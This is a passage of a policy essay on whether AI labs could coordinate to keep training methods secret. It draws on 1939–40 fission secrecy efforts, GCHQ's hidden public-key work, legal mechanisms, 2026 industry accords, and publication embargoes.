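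*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, cites their admission that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, since many advances came from people who ignored their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons.

A bigger problem is that the model describes well-meaning parties who make mistakes about a shared goal. DeepSeek publishes partly to recruit researchers, and Zuckerberg releases models partly because he thinks wide access makes the world safer. Better estimates of the danger might not change either policy. If one of the seven labs is certain to publish, *P* is 100% however careful the other six are. Voting doesn't solve this, because a lab that benefits from publishing has little reason to accept losing. Bostrom and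 colleagues consider excluding any party that would ignore the result, but an excluded lab could still publish.

### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

In 1939 a few physicists tried to organise this kind of secrecy. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy. If it also releases enough new neutrons, they can split more nuclei and keep the reaction going, gradually in a power station or almost instantly in a bomb.

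Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists thought, correctly, that the chain reaction he then had in mind would not work. They also considered secrecy alien to science.

News that uranium could split reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that it might be necessary to stop publication, and that he would send a cable if anyone agreed on a plan. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had given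 up, and in mid-March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Only the Columbia physicists were doing a similar experiment. They had reached the same result and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay printing. When he heard about the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the average number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

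At the end of March, Szilard and another refugee, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

The plan quickly won support from two prominent British physicists, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results, although he doubted that secrecy was possible. The organisers also recruited John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

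Joliot refused because he believed in open international science, and his team had practical objections too. The pact was unprecedented and, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community were promoting it, so they doubted that everyone would keep it. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and funding for their work on nuclear power. They thought a bomb was many years away, and that Germany would probably get hold of manuscripts circulating in four countries. They had probably seen a news release that wrongly said Americans had already announced their result. In early April Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now".

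The Columbia group then told the *Physical Review* to go ahead with publication. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French paper, which estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. The paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Joliot may have underestimated how soon a bomb was possible, so the unilateralist's curse explains part of his decision. But he also had something to lose by staying silent and little evidence that others would do the same. A publishing lab would have similar doubts if OpenAI or Anthropic asked it to stop.

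### The American system of 1940

The war brought about some of the secrecy that Szilard had failed to get. By the end of 1939 scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission, though Americans and Soviets hadn't. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor in February 1940. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite to slow them down. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the group, eventually persuaded Fermi to keep it secret.

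German physicists later measured carbon's absorption themselves and got it wrong. They gave up on graphite and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Trust in a wrong result kept capable people from pursuing the right approach, as it did with OpenAI's mistaken scaling rule.

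The secrecy still had gaps. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of neptunium, the first step in making plutonium for a bomb. They hadn't seen any connection with fission. Louis Turner, who had worked out that this step could lead to material for a bomb, had recently agreed to withhold his own paper.

Protests about the neptunium paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a voluntary review system. Journal editors sent papers on fission to his committee, which released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks his committee controlled the publication of all American fission research, without government help.

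AI labs have no equivalent of Tate or Breit. A fission paper had to get past an editor to reach other physicists, but DeepSeek can put a report on its website.

### What the silence gave away

The new restraint was itself public. TIME reported on the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific journals and noted that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred from foreign journals that Western physicists were working on a weapon. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short anniversary article, says that he came across recent issues while serving in the army and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to resume its own research.

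The letter's effect is uncertain. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and Soviet intelligence had other evidence of the Western programmes. Flerov had also discovered a form of fission, so he knew what should have been in those journals. He learned from the silence that there was something to find, much as rival labs did from o1-preview in 2024, but he didn't learn how to build a bomb.

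Soviet physicists also had everything that Western journals had printed before the silence. Maslov (1941) wrote in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* that recent research, most of it published abroad, pointed to a possible chain reaction in uranium-235. Two physicists at an institute in Ukraine had proposed a bomb design without knowing about the secret work in the West, according to Wilson Center's *Conclusion of Radium Institute of Academy of Sciences on Invention of UIPhT* (1940).

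Spies supplied much of the rest. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the early atomic programmes, says spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design of the plutonium bomb, which came from two separate people. It judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without them. Britain and America had also bought up most of the world's good uranium ore, but the theft weakened that policy because the stolen design used plutonium, which the Soviets could make from poor ore. Published training methods can weaken export controls on AI chips in the same way.

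### A secret that needed no agreement

GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, kept public-key cryptography secret for years without having to coordinate with anyone. Before this technique, two people had to share a secret key in advance to exchange secret messages. Public-key cryptography lets strangers do so. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private the only key that can unlock it.

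James Ellis of GCHQ showed by 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related method the next year. GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, but published nothing.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the idea without knowing about Ellis's work. The next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a practical system, RSA, that was essentially the same as Cocks's. By the time outsiders published them, the general idea had been secret for over six years and Cocks's method for about four. GCHQ didn't reveal that it had been first until 1997.

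GCHQ could keep its method secret because it had no commercial rivals with the same method and no product that would reveal it, and because its staff faced prosecution if they talked. Few people outside government were doing research in cryptography. Once that changed, GCHQ's silence could no longer keep the method secret, because Diffie and Hellman wanted to publish and had no obligation to GCHQ to stay quiet.

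An AI lab with a method that only cuts training costs could be in GCHQ's position, but it is unlikely to stay there for six years when dozens of well-funded companies are looking for the same savings.

### Who would have to join, and why they might

An agreement among AI labs to keep a method secret would have to include every lab that has the method and is free to publish it. Szilard and his friends had most of the relevant laboratories on their side, but one team in Paris defeated their effort by publishing. Today the agreement would have to include the leading closed labs, the Chinese open-weight labs, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon, Mistral and probably IFM. It would also have to bind their staff.

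Members would need to notice when someone broke the agreement, which is easy because anyone can read a published paper. But a lab can't take a method back once others have downloaded the description. In this respect secrecy is harder to enforce than a pause in development, where a country that catches its rival early still has time to restart its own research. Gan finds that two countries can sustain a pause only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, the time to respond shrinks as computing power grows, and the agreement holds for 18.9 months. Secrecy leaves no time to respond, so the penalty has to be large enough to stop a lab from publishing in the first place.

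Private leaks are harder to detect. If Moonshot trained a model with Anthropic's secret method, Anthropic might never find out, and Moonshot could claim, truthfully or not, to have found the method itself. The agreement would have to treat a lab that rediscovers a method the same as a lab that learned it from a member, because otherwise any leak could be passed off as a rediscovery.

Followers would want something in return for keeping their results secret. The 1939 plan offered them other laboratories' unpublished results and a way to prove they had made a discovery first. Szilard later suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up the chance to make a name for themselves. AI labs could protect scientific credit by depositing dated descriptions of their work with a trusted body. That might satisfy some researchers, but it wouldn't replace the users and recruits that a lab attracts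 by publishing.

Sharing methods among members would be a stronger incentive to join, but it would defeat part of the purpose of secrecy. In the earlier example, four labs find a method in months 0, 6, 12 and 18. A and B keep it secret, while C and D would publish. If A and B persuade C to join by sharing their methods immediately, the public gets the method six months later, when D publishes in month 18, but C gets it 12 months earlier, in month 0.

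Sharing also creates more opportunities for leaks. Suppose each lab that has the method has a 1% chance per month of leaking it. If A, B and C all have it from the start, the chance of a leak before month 18 is 42%. If they all stay silent but find it separately, the chance is 30%. Leaders who want few labs to have dangerous methods would do better to give followers money or computing power, though extra computing power speeds up the followers' own research.

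New labs are the remaining difficulty. A group that includes every capable developer may be incomplete within a year. Amazon, for example, joined the open-weight labs in late 2026. If the number of labs with a method rose from seven to 14, the chance that at least one would wrongly publish it would rise from 52% to 77%. Members could invite new labs as they appear, but each newcomer could demand large concessions for joining, because it could reveal the secret on its own.

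### What the law can do

Governments could compel some labs to stay silent, but the existing laws have large gaps. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. Thousands of these orders are in force. But the office learns about inventions from patent applications, so a lab can avoid the system by not applying. Most labs that publish a training method have no reason to patent it first.

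Export controls have a similar gap. American rules generally exempt technology that is already public and most basic research that scientists intend to publish. Even if the government put a training method on its control list, a lab that needed a licence to send the method privately to a company in China could usually put it on a public website instead. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a rule from the last days of the Biden administration banned exports of closed models' weights to America's adversaries. It didn't apply to published weights, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

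Congress could remove these exemptions, but the courts might block the change. American courts strongly disfavor prior restraint, which means preventing speech rather than punishing it afterwards. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that licensing rules unlawfully kept a mathematician from publishing encryption code. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the question is still open.

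Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret as soon as anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the act to stop *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Bostrom and colleagues note that only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and all had kept it secret, but the magazine's staff had worked it out themselves. A court blocked the article for about six months, until a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information and the government dropped the case. A comparable law for AI might delay one publisher, but others could still work out the same information and publish it.

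The Chinese government has broader powers. It keeps a list of technologies that companies can't export without permission, and in 2020 it added algorithms that recommend content, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. Its patent law requires a security review before anyone files a foreign patent on an invention made in China. Officials can also pressure companies informally. Beijing could probably stop the Chinese labs from publishing methods, but it has so far encouraged openness.

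The United States and China together could regulate all of the ten possible publishers considered earlier except Mistral and IFM. The US government could make secrecy a condition for selling advanced chips to these two, but that would mean asking them to give up publishing, one of their main advantages over larger rivals.

Any lab can legally keep its own methods private, but competitors that agree to withhold research may be breaking competition law. The US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case in 1969. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

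AI labs would have a better justification than the carmakers, since their agreement would be meant to reduce harm. But it would also protect the leaders' profits, and a regulator could reasonably suspect that this was its real purpose. Labs would need an exemption or an order from a government before they could make detailed promises to one another without legal risk.

### The argument over restricting publication

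In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI argue for much stronger controls on AI in general. They think the present course of development will probably end in catastrophe. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, and they expect the world to need it. They list the security of algorithmic secrets among the subjects researchers should study to prepare for a halt.

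Secrecy matters to such a plan because a halt would rely heavily on counting and controlling chips, and better methods make each chip more useful. Suppose governments ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations. If published methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, after two years a permitted run could achieve what would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations when the ban began. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and eventually inspect computers that universities and small companies own. Restricting publication would delay that.

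Caputo's work suggests why that extra time might be short. He argues that regulators have been able to watch the most capable developers because only a few companies could afford enormous pretraining runs. If progress comes increasingly from other sources, such as reasoning, he expects many more companies to reach the frontier by more varied routes. He is writing about laws that use compute thresholds, but the problem is worse for secrecy, because a regulator who overlooks one lab out of 20 can still supervise the other 19, while a secrecy agreement may protect nothing if it leaves out one capable publisher.

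His prediction is only partly right so far. He made it in early 2025, when several labs were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs, and Meta and Moonshot have since claimed big improvements in pretraining. But the number of strong developers has grown anyway, which is what matters for secrecy.

By the end of the war, according to CERN Courier, Szilard himself was one of the leading scientists who told policymakers that nobody could keep the ideas behind the bomb secret, and that many countries could build one if they had the fissionable material. These scientists wanted international control instead. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissionable material, and they are much easier to count than ideas, which is a good reason to put them at the centre of any agreement. Secrecy would still be useful because, even if some ideas leak, it can make a limit on chips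 last longer.

### Agreements and proposals in 2026

The agreements governments and companies announced in 2026 did little to restrict publication. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could adopt all three and still publish its training methods.

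A few days earlier the United States had announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments could use these talks to discuss publication, and any agreement covering most of the publishing labs would need them both. But neither the dialogue nor the channel obliges any lab to keep a method secret.

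Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators in labs, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Labs could coordinate on speed without agreeing on what to publish. The open letter that Nvidia signed in July, by contrast, opposed early restrictions on open models.

Some proposals for slowing AI would even require more openness. Gan describes Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and both countries would make their research transparent so that each could check the other's work. Governments could in principle share the research only with inspectors, but each country would then be showing its best methods to its main rival, and many more people would have to keep the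 secret.

### Embargoes, leaders and the most dangerous methods

A full agreement may not be possible, but labs could still delay publication. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and had made internal approval harder to get. Former staff said the company wanted to protect its competitive position. OpenAI's four-month delay of the GPT-3 paper was an earlier, one-off example.

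Researchers give up less under an embargo than under permanent silence, because they still get credit in the end. The embargo's effect depends on whether other labs observe it too. In the four-lab example, C finds the method in month 12 and D finds it in month 18. The table shows when the method becomes public if only C waits before publishing, and if both C and D wait.

| Length of embargo | Public date if only C waits | Public date if C and D both wait |
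|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| 3 months | Month 15 | Month 15 |
| 6 months | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| 12 months | Month 18 | Month 24 |

For the first six months, C gets the full benefit of waiting without any agreement. After that, it needs D to wait too. So a publishing lab worried about a method could usefully delay its paper on its own for about as long as it expects to be ahead of the next publisher. If C and D find the method in the same week, as DeepSeek and Moonshot nearly did with reasoning models, C achieves nothing by waiting alone.

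An agreement among the leaders would be easier to negotiate than one among all the labs, but it would add less secrecy, because the leaders already keep most of their training methods secret. It would have made more difference when OpenAI and DeepMind were still publishing their main discoveries. The leaders could now slow followers down by agreeing to delay the launch of models with conspicuous new abilities, but that would cost them revenue and risk a competition lawsuit. It might also provoke other labs into publishing more, as OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's weights did.

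Labs could instead publish most of their work and withhold only the most dangerous methods. This would preserve most of the benefits of open research, and publishing labs would give up less. Breit's committee worked this way, but the approach only works if someone recognises which methods are dangerous. McMillan and Abelson published an important step towards plutonium because they didn't realise what it was. A similar committee in February 2024 would almost certainly have approved DeepSeek's paper on GRPO, because the algorithm's importance became clear only after OpenAI launched o1-preview.

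Readers can also use what a lab publishes to infer what it has left out. After the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic project with deliberate omissions. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts how Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a group of physicists in Pennsylvania who started from the report and worked out some of the missing physics in a series of seminars.

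Selective secrecy is more promising for data than for algorithms. A general learning algorithm such as GRPO can train a model to solve equations or to break into computers, so labs can't withhold the dangerous use and publish the harmless one. But a set of reinforcement-learning tasks in hacking, or a collection of data on making viruses more infectious, is more obviously dangerous, and a lab could leave it out of its report without making the rest useless. Most labs already keep their training tasks private, so promising to withhold the dangerous ones would require little change from them, though it would require more from fully open developers such as Ai2 and IFM.
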